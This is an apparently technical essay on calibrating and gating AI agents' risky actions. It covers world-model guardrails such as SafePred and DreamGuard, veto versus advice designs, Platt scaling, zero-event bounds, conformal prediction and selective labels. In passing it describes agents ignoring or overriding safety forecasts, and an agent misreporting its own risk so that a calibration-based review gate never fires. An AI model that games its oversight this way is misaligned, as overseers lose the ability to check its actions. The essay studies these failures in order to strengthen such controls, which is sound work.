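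His live training also includes a small bonus that discourages extreme answers. In the simplest version, the bonus for a stated probability c is 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which moves the best answer from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. About 6% of the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, so the best answer would be about 18% on average. The trained agent stated 16% on average. Its overstatement is therefore roughly what this reward would produce, and recalibration could correct it afterwards.

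### The step number as a rival predictor

Hathidara's first experiments used recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). He had one recorded attempt per game and cut it at different steps, which gave about 1,000 training examples per environment. The table shows how well various signals separated steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones in other recordings.

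| Signal (AUROC) | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy of the untrained model | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

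After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. The WebShop results are the least certain because they are based on only about 20 steps from successful attempts.

A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. It can do this because failed attempts last longer. In the live ALFWorld tests, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of the steps, so failed attempts were about four times as long on average. A late step therefore almost always belongs to a failed attempt. The step number is of little use to a gate, though, because it can't distinguish between attempts at the start, and by the time it is informative the agent has already done most of its work.

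To test whether training had taught the agent anything else, Hathidara removed the part of its confidence that step number and length could explain. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.626 to 0.811, compared with 0.479 to 0.534 before training, so the agent had learned more than how long it had been running.

The last row of the table shows token entropy, an alternative that requires no training. It measures how evenly a model spreads probability across possible next words, and anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate it. On ALFWorld, the untrained model's entropy predicted success better than the trained confidence did. Training made entropy a worse predictor. On TextWorld its score fell to 0.399, which is worse than chance, because the model's entropy was now lowest on steps in failing attempts.

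### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without noticing whether a particular attempt is going badly. Suppose it attempts an easy task and a hard task six times each, succeeding five times on the easy one and once on the hard one. If it always gives the easy task an 80% chance of success and the hard task 20%, its AUROC across all twelve attempts, each counted once, is 0.83. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives successes and failures the same probability.

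Hathidara separated these two abilities by having the agent attempt each of 128 live ALFWorld tasks several times. He looked at the first three steps, where the step number has almost no predictive value. Across all tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 afterwards, depending on the reward version. When he compared successful and failed attempts only within the same task, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no significant improvement. These within-task comparisons used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed results both before and after training, too few to rule out a modest gain.

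The agent did learn to recognise difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In a separate test where the untrained model always chose the most likely word, it stated exactly 50% at the first step on every task.

In TextWorld, an apparent exception, the comparison within tasks improved by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the average AUROC was only 0.506 after training, which is close to guessing. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward. A control agent that he rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.517.

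Expected calibration error (ECE) on ALFWorld fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its stated confidence had previously averaged 47.5%.

Such a predictor could help decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, although Hathidara found that training added little to the untrained agent's ability to sort whole tasks. Gating commands requires judging whether the next command is dangerous in the current attempt, and the experiments don't show that the agent learned to do this.

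The method would also be harder to apply to harmful outcomes than to successful ones. Hathidara trained the live ALFWorld agent on 45 tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed, with six attempts at a time. If 5% of deletions were harmful, six attempts would include a harmful one only about a quarter of the time. No company would let an agent practise dangerous deletions on a real customer database, either.

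### Forecasting consequences before an action runs

Another approach is to forecast an action's outcome and then judge the forecast. A model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action is called a world model.

SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, uses a large language model as its world model. The model receives the current screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

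Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets a project running by changing the computer's main Python version, which can break other software that depends on the old version.

On the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks with no policy violation, whether or not the agent finished them, from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which tests resistance to planted instructions, this compliance rate rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks. There is less evidence on delayed risks. On the OS-Harm tasks that involve them, compliance was 93.2% without a guardrail and 100% with SafePred. These percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, so the improvement would be three tasks.

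Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model to do the forecasting. It learned to match roughly 1,500 predictions by larger models, with no recorded outcomes to correct them. These training examples came from OS-Harm, the benchmark also used to test the smaller model.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, avoid written forecasts altogether. Their guardrail works on numerical summaries:

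1. A language model converts the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary of the run from step to step, predicts what that summary would be after the action.
3. From the predicted summary, DreamGuard calculates an immediate-hazard score for the action itself and a prefix-risk score for harm that may be building up over several steps.
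4. It blocks the action if the hazard score reaches one threshold. It puts the action on hold if a combination of the hazard score and recent prefix-risk scores reaches another. Otherwise the action passes.

Training requires someone to identify the first hazardous step in each unsafe run. Starting at that step and going backwards, the prefix-risk labels are 1, 1, 0.51, 0.26, and then 0 for all earlier steps. Lin and colleagues chose this schedule themselves, so a prefix-risk score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such runs end in harm.

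DreamGuard sets its thresholds using only safe runs. It takes the highest score in each run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these runs would trigger it. This limits false alarms on similar runs but gives no guarantee about missed hazards. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually accumulating risk, then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks. They also tested SafePred.

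| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's false alarms rose from 3.7% of safe runs on SafetyDrift to 29.4% on AgentDojo, so a company would have to reset the thresholds with its own data. Every SafetyDrift percentage is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests a test set of about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so those results are less precise than they look. SafePred's poor results come from a competitor's tests and a different measure, but they suggest its near-perfect scores may not carry over to other benchmarks.

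DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per decision, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds. The forecast also seems to help. When Lin and colleagues scored the current summary instead of the predicted one, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4% and the guardrail caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

The results above all come from recorded runs. A live test used simulated tools and an agent based on GPT-5.1, with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Without a guardrail, 18.75% of the unsafe cases ended safely. DreamGuard raised this to 72.9%, three cases more than the next-best guardrail, TS-Guard, at 66.7%. With either guardrail, the agent succeeded on 90.4% of the harmless cases, compared with 94.2% without one.

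### Predictions as advice and as a veto

A system can be safer even if its predictor is inaccurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same agents in three settings to separate safety from predictive accuracy. In the first, the agent had no external predictions. In the second, it could consult a world model but was free to ignore its predictions. In the third, the world model checked proposed actions, and a gate blocked any rated too risky until the agent proposed an acceptable one. The design follows SafePred, and in the main tests the same language model served as both agent and world model.

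The table gives results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with limits on tools, files and information. Safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent exceeds those limits.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Task completion: no prediction | Task completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
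| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto improved safety for all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less work. Advice had no consistent effect. Small differences may be noise, since Qwen's score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of tests.

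The veto was less successful on IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and barely changed for the other two. Here too, the noise may be large. GPT-5.6 Terra never used the advice option on IS-Bench, but its safe completion rate was 27.5% without predictions and 22.0% when advice was available. Either the results vary by several points by chance, or offering advice changes the agent's behavior even when the agent doesn't use it.

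On HarnessAudit, agents consulted the adviser in only 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action was only 0% to 20%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found that many agents, especially the larger and more capable ones, often did not call a world model, and that some overrode its simulations with their own overconfident reasoning.

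The veto also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) used per task. On HarnessAudit, the average rose from 135,000 without predictions to about 850,000, a 6.3-fold increase. On IS-Bench, the ratio was about 3.2.

### Risky cases that the predictors missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs, so their predictions didn't influence any agent. Each model predicted whether the current action, or one of the next five, would break a safety rule. Several had fairly high accuracy but poor recall (another name for sensitivity). Accuracy is misleading when most actions are safe. In the invented month, a predictor that labelled every action safe would be 99.4% accurate but would miss all 59 harmful ones.

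For several models, recall dropped when they had to look beyond the current action, even where accuracy stayed stable. Some models recovered at longer distances. Access to the full safety rules for the task could improve recall.

Developers of predictive guardrails can object that this test is stricter than a gate requires, because each forecast concerned one exact future action. If a model predicted a leak three actions ahead and it happened four actions ahead, the model was wrong about both actions, although the warning would have been useful. DreamGuard's prefix-risk score is easier to get right because it only has to indicate that a hazard is near. A distant forecast also requires the model to predict both the agent's next actions and the environment's responses.

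### Safety gains that survive corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions in the veto setting to test whether their content mattered. In separate tests, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole prediction. They also replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table gives some of the results for Qwen on HarnessAudit.

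| Feedback | Risk verdict used by the gate | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox run | From the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed prediction gave the highest safety score of the five. The gate blocked actions the predictor rated safe and admitted those it rated risky. The agent finished very little of its work, which left it few opportunities to break a rule. With Gemini, the safety score was a perfect 100 and the completion score was 4.7.

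The safety of the whole system is a poor measure of its predictor, because it also depends on how much the gate blocks and how the agent reacts. To judge the predictor, a developer can compare its forecasts with recorded outcomes, using recall and calibration. To judge the gate, the developer has to report safety and task completion together, ideally alongside results for a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. If the random gate is just as safe, the predictions have not improved safety.

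The other corruptions are weaker evidence against predictive guardrails, because all four kept the predictor's original risk verdict, so the gate could still stop actions rated dangerous. They show that a safety gain doesn't always require an informative explanation. But the explanation may help an agent find an acceptable alternative, which could be why Qwen completed less work when it received unrelated text.

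The sandbox results are mixed too. For Qwen and GLM, accurate information about the proposed action gave about the same safety score as the ordinary prediction. For Gemini, accurate information raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and the completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Zhao and colleagues stress that violations still occurred later in the runs, because a sandbox test of one action doesn't cover what the agent does next.

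In one household task, an agent had to pour water near a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model generated advice to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, but this time the world model gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the task failed its safety check. The world model had correctly identified the danger, but the system relied on a risk score that nobody had checked against outcomes.

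*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that forecasts can help. The researchers trained one model to forecast how a run would continue and then judge whether the run was safe. The training rewarded a forecast partly for matching the actual continuation and partly for helping the model reach the right verdict. On LPS-Bench, a benchmark of risks in long tasks, 7.5% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 21.1% against a version without forecasts and 5.3% when the model was given the true continuation instead. The forecasts also helped agents complete more harmless work on AgentDojo, so the extra safety didn't come from blocking more actions.

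The system's training data contains no real accidents. A simulator generated the tool results in all its training runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote the safety labels and the summaries of what happened next.

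## Checking and correcting the predicted probabilities

In the household task with the live power strip, the gate relied on a predicted risk of 0.45. The developers could have tested how accurate such predictions were by collecting a few hundred actions with a predicted risk near 0.45 and checking whether about 45% of them went wrong.

### Predicted against observed frequencies

To check a predictor, an analyst takes actions that ran long enough ago for most harm to have surfaced, groups them by their logged probability, and counts the harmful outcomes in each group. The probability has to be the one the gate used at the time, because rescoring old actions with a newer predictor would test the newer predictor, possibly on its own training data.

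The table shows invented results for 1,000 deletions that all ran and were correctly labeled. The 95% interval gives the range of true harm rates reasonably compatible with the count. The last two columns show two possible corrections.

| Predicted | Deletions | Harmful | Observed | 95% interval | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.4–2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
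| 2% | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12–32% | 17% | 20% |
| 20% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 26–55% | 35% | 40% |

The predictor understates the risk of the most dangerous deletions by about half. The 2% group also did worse than the 5% group, but their intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

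Platt scaling replaces a score s with a corrected probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b))

Logistic regression on past outcomes finds the slope w and the shift b. If the score is already a probability p, the regression should use its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that w = 1 and b = 0 leave p unchanged. The fit in the table has w = 1.24 and b = 1.11. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every group. It raises the 5% prediction to 7.3%, further from the observed 3%, because the groups with higher predictions need a large increase.

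Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It fits the rising step function with the smallest squared error. The usual algorithm goes through the groups in order of score and merges neighbours whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher harm rate. In the table, it merges the 2% and 5% groups, which together had 18 harmful deletions out of 500, or 3.6%. Merging also removes any difference in ranking between the two groups, whereas Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the original order.

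*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) explains that Platt scaling needs less data when the true relationship between scores and probabilities roughly follows the S-shaped curve it assumes, but gives biased results otherwise. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising relationship but tends to overfit small samples. *Classifier Calibration* reports that Platt scaling can worsen calibration in some score ranges.

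Both methods need data that the predictor was not trained on. A predictor that has memorised its training cases may separate them perfectly, and *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) points out that isotonic regression would then output only 0 and 1. For Platt scaling, John Platt also proposed softening the labels, as *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes. With N harmful examples, each gets the label (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so if there were four harmful deletions, each would be labelled 0.83. Harmless examples get a label slightly above 0. Softer labels make the fitted curve less likely to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1 based on only a few cases.

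Predictors of rare harm often need a large correction because developers discard many harmless examples before training. Suppose a company trains on all 50 harmful deletions in the invented month but only 50 of the 950 harmless ones. The predictor learns that half of deletions are harmful, although the true share is 5%. Keeping only 1 in 19 harmless cases multiplies the odds of harm by 19, so subtracting ln 19 from the predicted log odds corrects them exactly. Platt scaling can learn this shift if its input is the predictor's log odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that if the input is raw probabilities instead, Platt scaling can't properly correct even a predictor whose only error comes from the discarding. This failure is easy to miss because Platt scaling still improves the inflated predictions.

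### NEXUS and its synthetic plans

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, applied both methods to a gate for agents. NEXUS reads an agent's plan before any tool runs and describes it with nine features:

- the number of steps, and how many involve files, databases and the network (four features)
- whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something (three features)
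- the total estimated cost
- the number of different tool categories

A logistic regression turns these features into a risk score. NEXUS makes most decisions by fixed rules and uses the score in some of the rest. For example, if a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS blocks it when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user.

Hossain and colleagues used 428 synthetic cases generated from nine templates. On 128 test cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085 for the raw score, 0.013 after Platt scaling and 0.012 after isotonic regression. Platt scaling cut the error by a factor of about 6.5. They write that it had the lowest error, but isotonic regression's was 0.001 lower, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases. Having only 60 cases for fitting the corrections was a better reason to choose Platt scaling.

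Adding the score to the rules raised the share of plans that received the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The whole gain came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked instead of referring them to the user. This didn't require calibration, because a suitable threshold on the raw score would have produced the same decisions. Calibration would matter for a threshold based on costs, as in the invented month.

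A synthetic benchmark can't show whether the probabilities would be right in real use. Of the 128 test plans, 103 (80%) were unsafe, compared with 0.59% of actions in the invented month. If safe and unsafe plans looked the same in both settings and only their proportions differed, a plan with a calibrated 75% risk on the benchmark would carry a risk of about 0.4% in the company's traffic. The labels are also the benchmark designers' judgements of plans that never ran, so they include none of the unexpected outcomes that make real logs useful. Hossain and colleagues describe results on their own templates as upper bounds and call for tests on live agents.

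In another of their tests, NEXUS could not separate many harmful tasks from harmless ones, and no correction to its probabilities could fix this. The test used AgentHarm, a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, which often pairs tasks that use the same tools and differ only in the user's intent. NEXUS's features described the tools but not the request, so the two tasks in many pairs had identical features. A calibrated score for such a pair can do no better than give each task a 50% probability of being harmful.

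### Correcting agents' confidence in success

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* fits a similar logistic model to 48 features of an agent's token probabilities, such as how they change between steps, to estimate whether the finished attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656, which the best version of the model reduced to 0.031. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102.

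On the harder exam, temperature scaling left an error above 0.43. This method divides the log odds by a single number, so it can lower an overconfident 95% towards 50% but never below it. When an agent rarely succeeds, its predicted probabilities also need a downward shift, which the constant b in Platt scaling provides.

As with Hathidara's trained agent, much of the improvement on the exam seems to come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, since AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. An AI judge supplied the success labels and agreed with human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases checked. The 5 to 10% disagreement is larger than the remaining calibration error, so nobody can tell whether the probabilities are accurate to within three points.

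### A small average error can hide the dangerous actions

Suppose a predictor scores 10,000 actions. It correctly gives 9,900 of them a 0.1% chance of harm. It gives the other 100 a 10% chance, but 40% of them cause harm. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which most developers would consider excellent. Yet the predicted probabilities add up to about 20 harmful actions, and about 50 occur.

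Predicting 10% when the actual rate is 40% costs the company money only if the gate's threshold lies between the two. If a review costs 2 dollars and a harm costs 100 dollars, the threshold is 2%, so a person reviews these actions either way. If the actions need a specialist whose review costs 20 dollars, the threshold is 20%, and all 100 actions run without review. The company then loses 4,000 dollars to save 2,000 dollars in reviews.

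A company can find such a group by making a separate table for each kind of action, especially the expensive kinds. There is evidence that agents' errors differ by tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found in a pilot study that tools that fetch evidence from noisy sources, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. A single correction for all tools would average over such differences. But each separate table contains fewer actions, and many tables will record no harm.

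### What a clean record can prove

If a group of actions has no recorded harm, isotonic regression may predict a 0% chance of harm for the next action, though the true rate could be well above that. If each action has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n independent actions all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3/n is the upper 95% bound on the harm rate after n actions without harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this bound to surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 patients.

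After 200 clean runs, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and one harmful run among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%. A company that wants to stop reviewing a kind of deletion would need at least 150 clean examples to lower the bound to the 2% threshold.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reported no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a company's labels catch only half of all harms, 3,000 actions with no labeled harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.2%.

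Averaging the bounds for separate groups can overstate the overall risk. If each of ten kinds of action has 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate for each kind could be as high as 1%. Averaging the ten bounds gives 1% overall, although the bound from the combined 3,000 runs is only 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this build-up of pessimism as a flaw of the rule. Using the combined bound for every kind could instead understate the risk of a particular kind, because one could have a failure rate near 1% while the other nine never failed.

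Agents' actions are rarely independent. If 3,000 clean commands came from 100 sessions of 30 commands each, and an agent that misunderstood its task would have made every command in the session harmful, the log contains only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, thirty times what it would be if the commands were independent. If the correlation between commands in the same session is only 0.1, the 3,000 commands carry about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.4%. Hathidara warns of the same problem with recorded attempts, since all steps of an attempt share one label, so he calculated confidence intervals in his live tests by resampling whole tasks.

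Counting sessions doesn't make the outcomes fully independent. If all the sessions used the same agent version, a web page with planted instructions could mislead the agent in the same way in all of them. A thousand clean sessions before anyone published such a page would be weak evidence about the risk afterwards.

### Drift, and the price of using recent data

A calibrated predictor can become miscalibrated when a company upgrades the agent, a tool's behaviour changes, or users start giving the agent different work. A change in the mix of actions doesn't always affect calibration. If agents propose twice as many deletions and 5% still cause harm, the 5% prediction remains correct. But if users start running the agent on live databases, and the predictor can't distinguish those from test copies, it may still predict 5% for deletions when 15% of them may now cause harm.

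The obvious remedy is to refit the correction regularly on a recent window of the log. A short window lets the correction adapt quickly but contains few harmful actions to learn from. One week of the invented month has 250 deletions, of which 12 or 13 would be harmful on average, give or take three or four. Among the week's 2,250 routine actions, the company could expect about two harmful ones, and roughly one week in ten would have none.

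Because some harms are discovered late, recent windows understate the harm rate as well as being noisy. In the earlier example, the company discovers half of the remaining harms every 30 days. If it recalibrated on only the last 30 days of actions, it would have found only about 28% of the harms from that period. Deletions with a true harm rate of 5% would appear to have a 1.4% rate, below the 2% threshold, and the gate would stop sending them for review. To avoid this, the company can leave out the newest actions or adjust for harms not yet discovered.

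After an upgrade, a company can also keep Platt scaling's old slope and refit only the shift b. This takes less data than fitting a whole curve, but it works only if the upgrade has changed the odds of harm by about the same factor for all actions. If the gate's own decisions are changing the outcomes, the next window may need another correction.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about what it forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and an opponent picks the sequence of events. If the method uses no randomness, the opponent can defeat it by choosing rain whenever the stated chance of rain is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster may choose its numbers partly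 at random, some method becomes calibrated in the long run against every possible sequence.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can keep its calibration error small whatever strategy Nature uses to choose the outcomes. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, could announce the correct probability each day, so there is a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that a single randomised forecasting strategy does well against all of Nature's strategies. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million for one point.

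A predictor can therefore pass a calibration test without having learned anything about dangerous commands. An even simpler way to pass, as long as the base rate stays constant, is to predict that rate every time, as the predictor that gave every action in the invented month 0.59% did. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

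Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which they split into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. In the example with 10,000 actions, the calibration part is 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009, about a fifth of the total score of 0.0043. Replacing each group's stated probability with its observed frequency removes this part, but reducing the rest requires sorting the actions into groups with less mixed outcomes.

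Their correction works as the data arrive. Whenever the predictor outputs 10%, the gate instead uses the harm rate among all earlier actions that received 10%, which in the example would soon be close to 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part, even if the events follow no stable pattern. Unlike the method of Foster and Vohra, it also keeps any skill the predictor has at sorting.

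Calibration tests are weaker when the forecaster benefits from the decision. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed expert who must pass a calibration test but wants to influence the person using the forecasts. The expert can pass while giving the same forecast for cases it knows have different probabilities. Suppose an agent reports the risk of its own actions, and those with a reported risk of 2% or more are reviewed. The agent knows that 900 of its actions have a 1% chance of harm and 100 have a 10% chance. If it reports 1.9% for all 1,000, it is perfectly calibrated, and none of them is reviewed.

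### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the outcome with a chosen frequency. Suppose a company predicts what each agent task will cost and wants ranges that contain the actual cost 90% of the time. It records how far past predictions missed, finds the margin that would have covered 90% of those misses, and puts this margin around the next prediction. The method works with any predictor, but it assumes that past and future tasks are exchangeable (their order carries no information), which is not true when there is drift.

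Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every outcome:

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here α is the miss rate used to set the current range, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. With a target miss rate of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each outcome inside the range raises α by 0.0005, so nine of them cancel one miss. A larger step size makes the ranges adjust faster to drift but also makes them less stable.

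They prove that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes. With these settings, the gap between the average miss rate and the target after T predictions is at most 181/T. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions but 18 points after 1,000, which is too loose to be very useful. The actual gap can be much smaller. When they predicted county votes in the 2020 US election from east to west, coverage with a fixed margin dropped sharply at time-zone changes, while coverage with the adaptive version stayed near 90%.

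*Green SARC* (2026), which limits agents' costs, calibrated a bound on short conversations and then used it on long ones. The fixed bound held in 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so it would have rejected affordable work. The adaptive method brought that rate back to 90.0%.

The guarantee holds only for the average over the whole stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. In the invented month, a method that covered all 9,000 routine actions and missed all 1,000 deletions would have exactly 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès warn that the miss rate may differ from the target in particular states of the environment. The company could run the method separately for deletions, but with 1,000 a month the bound would again be 18 points. Their 2021 guarantee for shorter periods also required assumptions such as knowing the size of the shift in advance.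 A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), calls these assumptions unrealistic and gives a bound without them.

Average coverage is almost meaningless when harm is rare, because a method that always predicted "no harm" would meet a 90% target. Conformal ranges are more useful for quantities such as cost or running time.

The adaptive method also requires checking, after each prediction, whether the outcome fell within the predicted range. Gibbs and Candès leave open how to handle outcomes that arrive late or in batches, and a blocked action has no outcome to check.

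## Actions that were blocked and so have no outcome

A gate blocks the actions with the highest predicted risk, so the actions left without a recorded outcome are not a random sample.

Suppose that one month the company's gate blocks 800 of 1,000 deletions and lets 200 run. Of the 200, 1% cause harm, which is 2 deletions. Of the 800, 6% would have caused harm if they had run, which is 48. The true harm rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, as before:

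overall rate = share allowed × rate among allowed + share blocked × rate among blocked = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

The log contains every number in this calculation except the 6%. An analyst who looks only at recorded outcomes finds 2 harms in 200 deletions and reports a harm rate of 1%.

Suppose also that a block costs 2 dollars in lost work, the same as a review, so blocking saves money only when the harm rate is above 2%. The analyst's figure is below that, which implies that the company should open the gate. The company would then expect 10 harmful deletions a month and a gain of 800 dollars, but it would get about 50 and lose 3,200 dollars. Recalibrating a predictor on this log makes the same mistake. A predictor that gives every deletion a 5% chance of harm is right on average, but it seems to overstate the risk fivefold when compared with the log, and Platt scaling would lower its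 estimate to 1%.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. The 95% interval for 2 harms in 200 is about 0.3% to 3.6%, which already excludes the true rate. A log a hundred times as long would only narrow the interval around 1%.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with bail decisions as the example. Medical researchers had already described a similar problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on verification bias, which distorts the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test when only selected patients go on to the definitive test. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

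The company can still use the log to judge a stricter gate. If a new rule would block 50 of the 200 deletions that ran, the company can look up what those 50 did. It can't do this for a looser gate, because the extra deletions that gate would allow never ran.

### Adjusting for recorded features

Sometimes the log records why the gate blocked some actions and allowed others. Suppose half of the proposed deletions are of temporary folders and half are of data folders, and the gate blocks far more of the data deletions.

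| Kind of folder | Proposed | Allowed | Harmful among allowed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 500 | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Data | 500 | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Temporary folders make up 90% of the deletions that ran but only half of those proposed. Weighting the two harm rates by the proposed shares gives the correct rate, 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%. Inverse propensity weighting, which divides each outcome by the probability that the action would run, gives the same answer. Deletions of data folders ran with probability 20/500, or 4%, so the two harmful ones count as 25 each, or 50 in 1,000 proposed deletions.

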